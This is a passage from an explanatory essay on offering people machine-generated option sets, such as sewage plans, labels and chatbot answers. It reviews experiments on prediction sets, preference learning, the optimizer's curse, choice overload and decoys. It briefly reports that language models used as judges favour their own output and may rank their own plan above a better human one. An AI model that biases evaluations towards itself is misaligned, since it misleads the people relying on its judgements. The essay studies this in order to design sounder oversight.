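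*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about distorted photographs in 16 categories. Some people had to choose from a classifier's list of possible labels, while others could also answer "Other" and give a different label. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier's first choice.

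People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also answer "Other", across the whole range of useful list lengths. The "Other" option let people recover when the right label was missing, but they did so less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right label was on the list. Except on easy images, people were also more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the right label was still on them.

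Althöfer's rule against overruling the machines therefore has some experimental support, but applying it to town planning would be a mistake. These participants were less accurate than the classifier on average, and every photograph had one right answer. A resident who rejects all five sewage plans may have a good reason that none of the plans' designers knew about.

### Did people beat the classifier?

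*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Each participant had to identify either an object in a photo taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels, and 50 saw a list of labels made by conformal prediction. People who were shown labels could still give a different answer.

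| Task | Classifier's first choice right | Right label on the conformal list | Average length of list | People with the list compared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | Better |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | Worse (59.1%) |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | Worse |

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with no help or with lists that always had three labels. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, so the improvement over three-label lists came from conformal lists being shorter on average and varying in length with the classifier's uncertainty. The lists did not consistently save time.

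Only the object task showed synergy. In the emotion task, people shown three labels were right 55.4% of the time. A random pick from the same three labels would have been right about 31% of the time, because the right label was among them in 94.4% of cases. People were much better than chance at choosing from the list, but worse than someone who always took the classifier's highest-scoring label. They could not do this because Cresswell and colleagues did not tell them which label that was.

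Differences in training may explain the pattern. Developers had trained the emotion and name classifiers on other examples from the same collections, labelled under the same conventions, while the participants had 20 practice examples. Whether a comment expresses annoyance or disapproval is partly a matter of convention, and the classifier had far more opportunity to learn that convention. The object classifier had not been trained on examples from the collection used to test it, and people did better than it did. Three tasks are too few to be sure, but any comparison between people and a machine should take into account where the right answers came from.

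The lists could also mislead people when the object classifier was poor at recognising an object, such as a battery or a blanket. People with lists tended to do worse on those objects than people without help. On others, such as candles and backpacks, people with lists sometimes did better than both the classifier and people without help.

### Better lists and a wildfire game

The best list of labels to show a person does not always contain the classifier's first choice. Suppose the chances are 40% that a blurry animal is a dog, 35% that it is a cat and 25% that it is a bear. A participant never confuses cats with bears, but calls either of them a dog 40% of the time when "dog" is on the list. Shown a real dog, the participant guesses evenly among the listed labels. With all three labels, the participant is right 49% of the time. With only "cat" and "bear", the participant gets every dog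 wrong but every cat and bear right, and so is right 60% of the time.

The numbers in this example, though not the animals, come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024). The researchers proved that finding the best list is computationally hard in general, and proposed a simple method that repeatedly adds the label that most improves the person's expected accuracy. They tested it on distorted photographs from the same collection that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used, with a simulated person who made the same kinds of errors as real people.

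| Distortion | Classifier alone | Simulated person alone | With the best conformal list | With De Toni's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Low | 89.5% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| High | 85.7% | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 79.2% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

At every level of distortion, the simulated person choosing from a list was more accurate than either the classifier or the person alone. Even at the highest level, where the person alone was almost 19 points less accurate than the classifier, the person with the list was about 8 points more accurate than the classifier. The person and the classifier made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. The results probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because De Toni's method had exact information about how the simulated person chose.

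In a separate simulation, De Toni's lists were a third to half as likely as conformal lists to include both the right label and the one the person most often mistook for it, even though they were longer on average. This suggests that a planner should avoid showing two plans that the evaluator is likely to confuse, which is another reason for options to differ visibly. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how these lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

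The experiment closest to choosing among near-optimal solutions used a computer game about wildfires. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play ten rounds each. The forest was a grid of 100 squares. At each step the player put out the fire in one square, and the other fires could spread. An AI agent trained on the game scored every possible move from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The player could choose only among moves within a set margin of the best score, with a small random adjustment.

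The best results came with a margin, or slack, of about 0.1. Players then did 29.65% better than players who could choose any burning square. They also did 2.31% better than the agent alone, which was far better than unaided players. Picking randomly among the allowed moves would normally mean choosing some that the agent scored lower, so the players were probably contributing some judgement of their own.

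The gain over the agent is small. If the agent lost 40 squares to fire in an average game, the players would have saved about one more. Straitouri and colleagues also picked the best margin after seeing the results, which tends to overstate its benefit, although several margins beat the agent. The score counted only healthy squares, which was also the agent's objective, so the players were correcting its mistakes at its own task. As in chess, people might not be able to improve on a stronger agent.

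### Choosing among ideas

Choices about photographs can be checked against a right answer, and choices about wildfires can be scored. Most proposals that people ask language models for have neither a right answer nor a score, so researchers usually ask other people to judge the choices.

In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, groups brainstormed and then chose the ideas they thought were best. The chosen ideas were on average no better than a random pick. In later work, people tended to choose ideas that seemed feasible and desirable over their most original ones. When told to choose creative ideas, they chose more original ones but were less satisfied with their choices.

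Whether this finding means that people are bad at selecting ideas, as is often assumed, depends on what the ideas are for. Someone who has to carry out an idea has good reason to prefer one that will work. The finding is more worrying when people ask a program for varied proposals because they want something new, since they may still pick the most familiar one. However, these participants were choosing among their own ideas, and they may judge a machine's ideas differently.

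For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited over 100 researchers to write ideas for research on language models and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. A language model chose one set of the AI's ideas from a large number of candidates, and a member of Si's team chose another set by hand. The hand-picked set scored about half a point higher overall on a ten-point scale.

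This suggests that a knowledgeable person can beat a machine's own ranking, but the evidence is thin because only one person made the selections. The reviewers' ratings are also an uncertain standard. Si and colleagues acknowledge that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and propose having researchers carry out the ideas to test whether the ratings were meaningful.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent many hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either an AI or an expert. Reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the AI's earlier advantage disappeared. The reviewers who first judged the ideas had evidently missed weaknesses that showed up only when somebody tried to do the work. This is not very surprising, because trustworthy intuition requires quick, clear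 feedback, which reviewers of research proposals seldom get. When the options are research projects, a week's trial of the two best candidates may be more useful than another round of opinions.

Choosing among short pieces of text is easier because people can judge them at a glance. Daniel Buschek and colleagues (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases at a time. More suggestions helped people find ideas but made their writing less efficient. Non-native English speakers benefited more, perhaps because a ready-made phrase saves them more work. The study measured how people wrote, so it doesn't show whether the phrases they picked were better than the program's first suggestion.

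### Letting a machine choose

If people select poorly for some tasks, a planner might let a program choose instead. In the chess simulations, the trained selector, which had learned from the results of many games, did better than the expert program when the two players were about equally strong. A program can often select well when results are as clear as the outcome of a game or the running time of software.

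A program may choose badly when it has no clear results to judge by. Language models used as judges tend to favour their own output, so a model might rank its own plan above a better one written by a person. A model that proposes several plans should not be the only judge of whether a person's plan is better. Hiding who wrote each plan might help a little, but the model may still favour features that its own plans tend to have.

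People have biases too, and may choose a persuasive but wrong answer. But when someone has to live with the plan, a machine selector has the same problem as the optimiser, because it may have no information on something the evaluator cares about.

The table compares the selections in this section with the machine's first choice or a random pick. For chess, it compares them with the stronger of the two players.

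| Task | Who selected | Comparison | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1985 | One club player | Stronger program | 220 rating points, but the team was weaker than the player alone |
| Chess, 1987 to 1995 | The same player | Stronger program | 75 to 300 rating points |
| Simulated chess, similar players | Trained program | Stronger player | 0.14 more of the points |
| Simulated chess, very unequal players | Trained program or chess program | Stronger player | None |
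| Objects seen briefly | 50 people with conformal lists | Classifier's first choice | Positive |
| Emotions in comments | 50 people with conformal lists | Classifier's first choice | 8 percentage points worse |
| Emotions in comments | 50 people with three labels | Random pick from the list | About 24 percentage points |
| Types of name | 50 people with conformal lists | Classifier's first choice | Negative |
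| Distorted photographs | Simulated person with De Toni's lists | Classifier's first choice | 6 to 8 percentage points |
| Wildfire game | Online participants | AI agent's first choice | 2.31% |
| People's own ideas | Groups | Random pick | None |
| AI research ideas | One researcher | Model's own ranking | About half a point out of ten |

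## What the evaluator's choice teaches the system

When a resident picks which of five sewage plans to build, a program can record the choice, infer what the resident probably values, and propose better plans next time. Lombardi and Pfenninger's procedure for energy systems does this with a handful of favourites, while companies that build chatbots use hundreds of thousands of choices.

### The standard choice model

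To learn from a choice, a program needs an assumption about how choices depend on values. Let u(i) be how much the evaluator values option i. The usual assumption is that the evaluator picks option i with probability

exp(b · u(i)) / the sum of exp(b · u(j)) over all options j

The number b measures how reliably the evaluator picks the option they value most. If b is 0, every option has the same chance. As b grows, the chance of picking the best option approaches 100%. With two options, the chance depends only on b and the difference in value. If one plan is worth one unit more than the other, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time when b is 1 and 99% of the time when b is 5.

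A low b may mean that the evaluator is tired or that the plans are hard to read. A program can't estimate both b and the scale of the values from choices alone, since doubling every value and halving b gives the same probabilities. Many programs therefore set b to 1.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula by assuming only that the evaluator's choice is, on average, within some margin of the best and that the program knows nothing else about how they choose. A wider margin gives a lower b. The model therefore describes someone who settles for a good enough option, which suits an evaluator choosing among near-optimal plans.

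The formula also implies, less plausibly, that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Suppose a resident is equally likely to pick plan A or plan B, and the planner adds a copy of A with one pipe moved. The model now gives each plan a one-third chance, so B's chance falls from 50% to 33%. But a real resident who likes B is unlikely to abandon it because a near-copy of A was added. Near-copies can therefore distort what a program learns, as well as waste the evaluator's time.

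### Which options teach the most

Suppose a program has two equally likely hypotheses about a resident, who mainly wants either to keep lorries away from the school or to protect the riverbank. The program shows the resident two plans, and b is 1.

| The two plans | Gap in value | Picks the first if the school matters | Picks the first if the river matters | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1, in opposite directions | 52% | 48% | 0.002 bits |
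| One spares the school, the other the river | 2, in opposite directions | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| The same, with more at stake | 5, in opposite directions | 99% | 1% | 0.94 bits |
| One spares both, the other neither | 5, in the same direction | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One bit is enough to identify which of the two hypotheses is true, so the system can learn at most one bit from a choice here. With many hypotheses, it could learn up to 2.3 bits from a choice among five plans.

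After a choice between the near-copies, the program can assign a probability of only 52% to the hypothesis that the choice supports, compared with 88% after a choice between the plans in the next row. The resident would have to choose between near-copies more than 250 times to provide as much information as one choice between those plans.

The plans in the last row may look nothing alike, but the system learns nothing from the choice because both hypotheses predict it. The number of differences between plans is therefore a poor guide to how much the system will learn from a choice, just as it is to how much the choice is worth to the evaluator.

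### Why the best set to offer is also the best question

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under certain assumptions, the same set of plans can best serve both purposes, pleasing the resident and learning about them. If the resident always picks the plan they value most, the set with the highest expected value of the chosen plan is also the most informative question of that size. Under those assumptions, the planner doesn't need to include a few odd plans just to learn what the resident prefers.

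They value a question by the expected value of the best single recommendation the program can make once it knows the answer, rather than by the number of bits of information it provides.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates this with four laptops. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life.

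| Laptop | Value to an editor | Value to a traveller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Fairly fast | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fairly long-lasting | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Long-lasting | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

The two middle laptops have the highest averages, but a shop that offers only those two gives each customer a value of 0.6. Offering the two extreme laptops gives each customer 1. The shop can also reach 1 by first asking customers which middle laptop they prefer, because the answer reveals the customer's type and the shop can then recommend the right extreme laptop. This is still no better than asking them to choose between the extreme laptops.

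The proof has three steps.

1. A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as an offer. Once the program knows the choice, it can recommend the chosen option, or a better one if there is one.
2. Take any set and replace each option with the best recommendation for someone who picks it. The new set is worth at least as much as an offer as the old set was as a question, because the evaluator can take the recommendation they would have received or any other member they like better. In the shop, this step turns the middle pair into the extreme pair.
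3. Suppose some set were a better question than the best offer. Replacing its options as in step 2 would produce an offer better than the best one, which is impossible.

The result also saves computing time. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that, with 506 products, an exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best offer. Repeating step 2 until the set stopped changing took a twentieth of a second, although this doesn't always find the best set.

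### Where noise weakens the result

Step 2 can fail because the evaluator may mistakenly pass over the recommendation that suits them and choose a worse one. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake.

If every option except the best has the same small chance of being picked by mistake, the theorem still holds for sets of up to a given size. The best set may then be smaller than the limit, because each extra option adds another chance of a mistake.

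Under the standard choice model, the best set of options to offer is only nearly the best set to ask about. With two options, it falls short by at most 0.28/b, because evaluators rarely choose an option that is much worse and lose little when they choose one that is slightly worse. The expected loss is greatest when the options differ in value by 1.28/b, where the evaluator picks the worse one 22% of the time. The limit rises to about 0.72/b with five options and 1.10/b with ten.

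This guarantee is useful when b is large compared with what is at stake. Viappiani and Boutilier also give an example with b equal to 1 and values between 0 and 1. The best pair to offer is worth 0.555, both as an offer and as a question. Another pair is worth 0.570 as a question but only 0.502 as an offer, so the planner has to choose between a better offer and a better question. But the best single recommendation is worth 0.55 without any question, so there isn't much to learn from someone who chooses this unreliably.

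Noise also reduces the worth of some sets much more than that of others. In the laptop shop, if b is 10, editors pick the faster of the two middle laptops only 73% of the time. The middle pair's worth as a question then falls from 1 to about 0.74, while that of the extreme pair hardly changes.

The theorem applies only to planning one question ahead. A program that will ask twenty questions might do better to start with a set that offers a worse immediate choice. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator has settled values and that the program's hypotheses include them. Slovic's review suggests that a resident seeing sewage plans for the first time may not have settled values yet. I still think the result is a good reason not to show people plans they are unlikely to want just to learn from their reactions.

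### What a correction reveals

A local edit is also evidence of what the person prefers. Jeon and colleagues treat almost any feedback as a choice from a set of things the person could have done, even if nobody listed them. To learn from the feedback, a program needs to know these options and what each would have led to. It can then use the same choice formula.

In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. The robot doesn't know whether the person minds it crossing the rug, minds it dirtying the rug, or wants it to reach the goal.

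| Feedback | Implied set | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two routes | The two routes | Crossing the rug is bad |
| Pushing the robot off its route | Every push the person could have given | Crossing the rug is bad, and so is dirtying its edge |
| Demonstrating a route | Every possible route | The same as a push, and that reaching the goal is good |

The system learns nothing about the goal from the comparison, because both routes end there. It learns nothing about the goal from the push either, because the robot bends its route to pass through the new point and keeps the same destination. Similarly, when a resident asks to move one treatment plant, the system learns a good deal about sites for that plant but nothing about whether the town needs a new sewage system.

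The program can learn more from a larger implied set, but it has to guess what is in it. Suppose the resident asks to move a plant from site 8 to site 3. If the program assumes they considered all twelve sites, it will infer that they like site 3 best. But they may only have wanted the plant away from the school and named the first other site that came to mind. The program also shouldn't treat the parts they left alone as approved, since they may not have looked at them. With an option set, the planner at least knows which plans the resident saw.

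In Jeon and colleagues' simulated tasks, the system learned most from demonstrations at first and more from comparisons later. Few residents could demonstrate a sewage plan, so planners will mostly have to rely on choices and corrections.

### Training language models on choices

Developers use the same choice model to train chatbots. People see two or more answers to a request and pick the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to score each answer so that the differences between scores predict the choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and adds that the formula doesn't imply that human values are a single number. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

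The older practice is to draw a few answers independently, from one model or several, and ask people to choose among or rank them. Language models tend to produce similar answers, so many of these choices are between near-copies.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer is secular, nobody's choice can reveal this difference. When the researchers drew four answers independently, only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. When they asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60% of the sets did.

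In one experiment, researchers trained models to favour particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, using choices from sets of either independently drawn or deliberately varied answers. With independently drawn answers, the trained models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked better than independent answers from 21 models. A language model made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a program can learn from varied sets when the choices are more consistent than real people's would be.

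A program can ask people to compare the pair of answers that would teach it the most. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had a model write sixteen answers to each request. A hundred small networks predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer, and the program asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

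With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The choices came from a simulated rater. The team also kept updating the chatbot as choices arrived, so better pairs account for only part of the tenfold reduction.

### Uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

Researchers disagree about which pairs of answers are best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for pairing answers that have almost the same score, because their order is the hardest to predict. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that chatbots learn poorly from such pairs and do better when one answer is clearly worse.

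The most direct comparison is in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Thirty language models answered each request, and a program picked two of the answers for a judge to compare. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a chatbot's average score on four tests and a reward model's score on another. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| How the program picked the pair | Chatbot's gain | Reward model's gain |
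|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both probably very good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good answer and one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap in quality that seems possible | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of answers with large gaps in quality did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Training on pairs of strong answers helped less than training on random pairs. This is a problem for collecting training data from option sets, because a good option set contains only strong answers.

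This is compatible with Viappiani and Boutilier, who asked how to learn one person's unknown values to recommend better options to that person. Melikidze and colleagues wanted to improve a chatbot's answers in general, and their judge was a language model that applied the same four criteria every time. A chatbot can learn a lot about truthfulness from an untruthful answer, but a resident choosing a plan gains nothing from seeing one that doesn't work. A developer who wants to give people useful choices and also train the system on bad answers could show people only good options, then pair the chosen answer with one that had already failed a check.

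### What a choice leaves open

A choice shows which option the evaluator preferred, but not why. Suppose a resident prefers a plan that has fewer treatment plants, keeps lorries away from the school and spares an orchard. Any of these could be the reason. If the program attributes the choice to the number of plants, it will predict this resident's choices correctly as long as the three features occur together. In another town, where they don't, it may recommend a single large plant beside a playground.

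Varied option sets make this problem worse because their plans differ in many ways at once. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, observe that a language model learns from any differences between the preferred answer and the other, including those the developer didn't intend. They favour pairs with a large difference in quality and few other differences, and selecting such pairs improved results on three standard tests. The versions of a plan before and after a local edit often form such a pair. A planner could therefore start with a varied set to find out roughly what the resident wants, then compare versions of the chosen plan that differ only in the lorry route or only in the orchard.

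Asking people for their reasons may also help. In a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues released, people explained 44% of their comparisons in writing. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, so it is safer to test a stated reason with another pair of solutions.

When evaluators' choices don't settle what a reward model should value, the language model it was built from can influence the result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical choices, starting from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The reward models built on Llama still tended to favour words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma words about relationships. An earlier comparison used two reward models, one from each family, that one developer had trained on the same choices.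 When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour answers written by the language model they were built from, whichever choices they were trained on.

Choices also don't reveal whether the chosen plan was good. Adding ten points to every plan's value leaves the probabilities in the choice model unchanged, so five excellent plans and five terrible ones can produce the same data. Letting the evaluator answer "none of these" helps, because the program can then compare each plan with having no plan.

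Developers usually test a reward model on choices they kept out of its training. This catches some errors, but if fewer plants and quieter roads always go together in the original choices, they will probably go together in the test too. A better test uses plans that separate them, such as one with a single plant whose lorries all pass the school.

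## How choosing from a set goes wrong

A system that learns from people's choices also learns from their mistakes. Li and Zhu calculated what a set is worth to an evaluator who always picks the plan that suits them best. Real evaluators misjudge plans, get tired, react to the other plans on the list, and depend on whoever wrote it.

### The plan that looks best

Suppose a resident compares five sewage plans with the same modelled score. The plans differ in value that the model leaves out, with a standard deviation of 4% of the lowest cost. The resident also misjudges each plan by a random amount with the same standard deviation, too high as often as too low. All these amounts are independent. The resident can't tell value from error, so they pick the plan with the highest sum of the two.

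A plan can come out on top because it is good or because the resident overrates it, and usually it is a bit of both. If s is the spread of unmodelled value and t the spread of the errors, the favourite looks better than an average plan by

1.16 · √(s² + t²)

On average, only s²/(s² + t²) of this apparent gain is real. In the table, t is always 4, and the last column assumes the varied plans cost 1% more than the optimum.

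| Spread of unmodelled value | Apparent gain | True gain | True gain minus the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

In the last row, the town would have done better to build the cheapest plan without asking anyone. The resident wouldn't notice, because the apparent gain is still 4.8. Adding the optimum to the set gives little protection, since the resident will usually choose a plan that looks better.

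*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave that name to the finding that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. The expected shortfall grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which all the options are equally good. With three options, the average shortfall is about 85% of the spread of the estimation errors, and with thirty it is about twice the spread. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the 2006 simulations but still found that the shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

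The curse also applies to the computer. If thirty plans would all cost the same and the model's cost estimates have independent errors of 2%, the cheapest-looking plan will cost about 4% more than the model predicts, so a planner who rejects the other plans to save that 4% will save nothing. In practice the errors are probably smaller, because all the plans share the same prices for pipes and labour.

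Smith and Winkler correct for this by discounting each estimate according to how unreliable it is. The resident should count only half of any apparent advantage in the first row of the table, and only a seventeenth in the last row. With the first row's discount, a plan that looks 5 better than the cheapest one and costs 3 more is worth only 2.5 extra, so the cheapest plan is the better choice.

Nobody knows these spreads in advance, but a planner can estimate the discount by asking the resident to rate the same plans twice, a few weeks apart and in a different order. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the correlation between the ratings estimates the share to keep. A prejudice that affects both ratings would look like real value, so this method tends to overestimate that share. If a second person wants the same things as the resident, averaging their independent judgements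 would raise the true gain in the first row from 3.3 to 3.8.

The discount matters most when the evaluator knows some options better than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so the box marked 60 is a worse choice than the box marked 50. An exciting plan that nobody has examined closely is rather like the box marked 60, so the planner should study it further before the town commits to it.

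### Too many options

In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which they offered shoppers at an upscale grocery store a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7, while people who chose from 6 rated theirs at 6.3.

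Later experiments often failed to find this effect, which many researchers had taken as proof that too much choice is harmful. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Published studies were somewhat more likely than unpublished ones to report harm.

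The results varied a lot around that average. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from more options. The amount of information about each option may matter too. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, people chose from 6 or 30 pencils. The number of pencils made little difference when the pencils differed in one listed attribute, but when they differed in six, people who chose from 30 were 0.81 standard deviations less satisfied than those who chose from 6, a large effect.

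Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: complex options, a difficult decision, uncertain preferences, and a wish to spend little effort. Once they took these into account, the overall effect of having more options was significant. The average effect could still be zero, since extra options can help some people and harm others. At least three of the four conditions apply to a resident looking at sewage plans for the first time. Only one may apply to an engineer who has run treatment plants for twenty years, so it makes sense to show the engineer more plans.

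We can learn little from these experiments about whether to show five plans or ten, because the small sets in Scheibehenne's analysis averaged seven options and the large ones 34. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a test of smaller sets on 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Each customer had asked a seller about a product without buying it, and received a message that showed the product alone or with up to three similar ones. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, customers were most likely to buy when the message showed two products. When it showed more, about two-thirds of the drop in purchases came from people who didn't start looking.

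The experiment is weak evidence for showing a town only two sewage plans. A councillor has to vote and can't ignore the choice the way a shopper can ignore a message. The experiment also measured sales, and a customer who buys nothing may have made a good decision. I would start with three to five plans and a short table of the attributes that differ most, and offer more plans on request. The full drawings should still be available, because an operator may react to a detail that the planner thought too minor for the table.

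### Decoys and the order of the list

Suppose plan A costs $2.0 million a year and sends 12 lorries a day past a school, while plan B costs $2.2 million and sends four. The planner adds plan D, which costs $2.1 million and sends 13. If the plans differ in nothing else, nobody should prefer D to A. But D can make A look better, because A beats D on both cost and lorries, while B beats D only on lorries. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and plan D a decoy.

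The attraction effect once seemed large and reliable, but *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) notes that recent research has raised doubts about its scope. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that it typically disappears when people experience the options, for example by tasting a drink, or see a photo of a hotel room instead of a number for its quality. They suggest that the effect may be limited to options described entirely by numbers. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) defend a wider role for it. An experiment with films had found an effect of precisely zero, but they suggest that some of these failures occurred because the decoy was not clearly worse than exactly one option.

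Option sets are more exposed to decoys than ordinary menus because they deliberately include plans like plan C in the smell example, which do worse on every modelled objective and so look just like decoys in a bare table of costs and lorries. It is better to show the plans on maps, where people can see what else differs, and to delete one of these worse-scoring plans only if it is also a near-copy of a better one. The planner can also remove a suspected decoy and ask the evaluator to choose again. An evaluator who then switches from A to B probably had no strong preference between them.

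The order of the options can affect a choice as much as their content, as it did for the passers-by who favoured the right-most article of clothing. Sorting a list by modelled score creates a further problem, because it shows the evaluator how the program ranked the options.

### When a shortlist beats either judge alone

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, worked out how much harm this can do. In their model, an algorithm ranks all the options and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. One option is truly the best, and both the algorithm and the person make mistakes. The probability that either of them produces a particular ranking is proportional to

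exp(−φ · d)

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is the judge's accuracy.

Suppose there are three plans and φ is 1 for both the algorithm and the person. Each alone puts the best plan first 67% of the time. If the algorithm shows its top two and the person picks between them, the person gets the best plan 69% of the time. The person can choose the best plan when the algorithm ranks it second, and the algorithm sometimes removes a plan that the person would have wrongly chosen. The person also rejects some of the algorithm's correct first choices, but slightly less often than they choose the best plan from second place. Donahue and colleagues proved that in this model, with any number of options, a shortlist of two always beats either judge alone if both judges are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently.

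The advantage disappears quickly if the person sees the algorithm's order and leans towards it. These are the results for the same three plans, calculated from Donahue and colleagues' formula.

| Weight the person gives to the algorithm's order | Chance of picking the best plan |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A quarter | 66% |
| Half | 62% |
| All | 55% |

If a person gives the algorithm's order a quarter of the weight, the pair already does slightly worse than either the person or the algorithm alone. A person who gives it full weight adds no knowledge of their own but still makes mistakes. Donahue and colleagues proved that such a pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate the person and the algorithm are and however long the shortlist is.

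Pairing an algorithm with a less accurate person can give worse results than using the algorithm alone. If φ is 1.3 for the algorithm and 1 for the person, the algorithm alone finds the best plan 74% of the time and the pair 71%. A less accurate algorithm can help a somewhat more accurate person, but a less accurate person helps an algorithm only if the two are almost equally accurate. This is consistent with the chess simulations, in which ordinary selectors stopped helping once one player was much stronger.

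Donahue and colleagues didn't test any of this on people, and nobody knows the right weight for a real resident. But the remedies are easy to apply. The planner can shuffle the plans, leave out the program's ranking, and ask the evaluator to write down their own ranking before discussing the program's. The planner should still show the costs, since a resident needs them to decide whether a quieter road is worth the money.

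### Who writes the list

Shuffling the options doesn't help if the right plan isn't among them. A program that only designs new treatment works will never suggest repairing the old sewers, and its five proposals may look so different that nobody notices the omission. If all five also rely on the same wrong population forecast, comparing them won't reveal the error.

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes an arrangement that addresses this. He contrasts it with a single AI agent that forms its own plans and carries them out, possibly in ways that nobody else can inspect. In an open agency, different systems do different parts of the work:

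1. People state a goal, a budget and other limits.
2. Varied AI systems propose plans.
3. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, and people use these assessments to decide.
4. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own budget and schedule.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler argues that most proposals in such a system are discarded, as most of a language model's drafts already are, so no single proposal has to be trustworthy. Plans also have to be clear enough for other systems to carry out, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He intends this approach for tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, but a single agent may do perfectly well at driving a car, which requires fast decisions.

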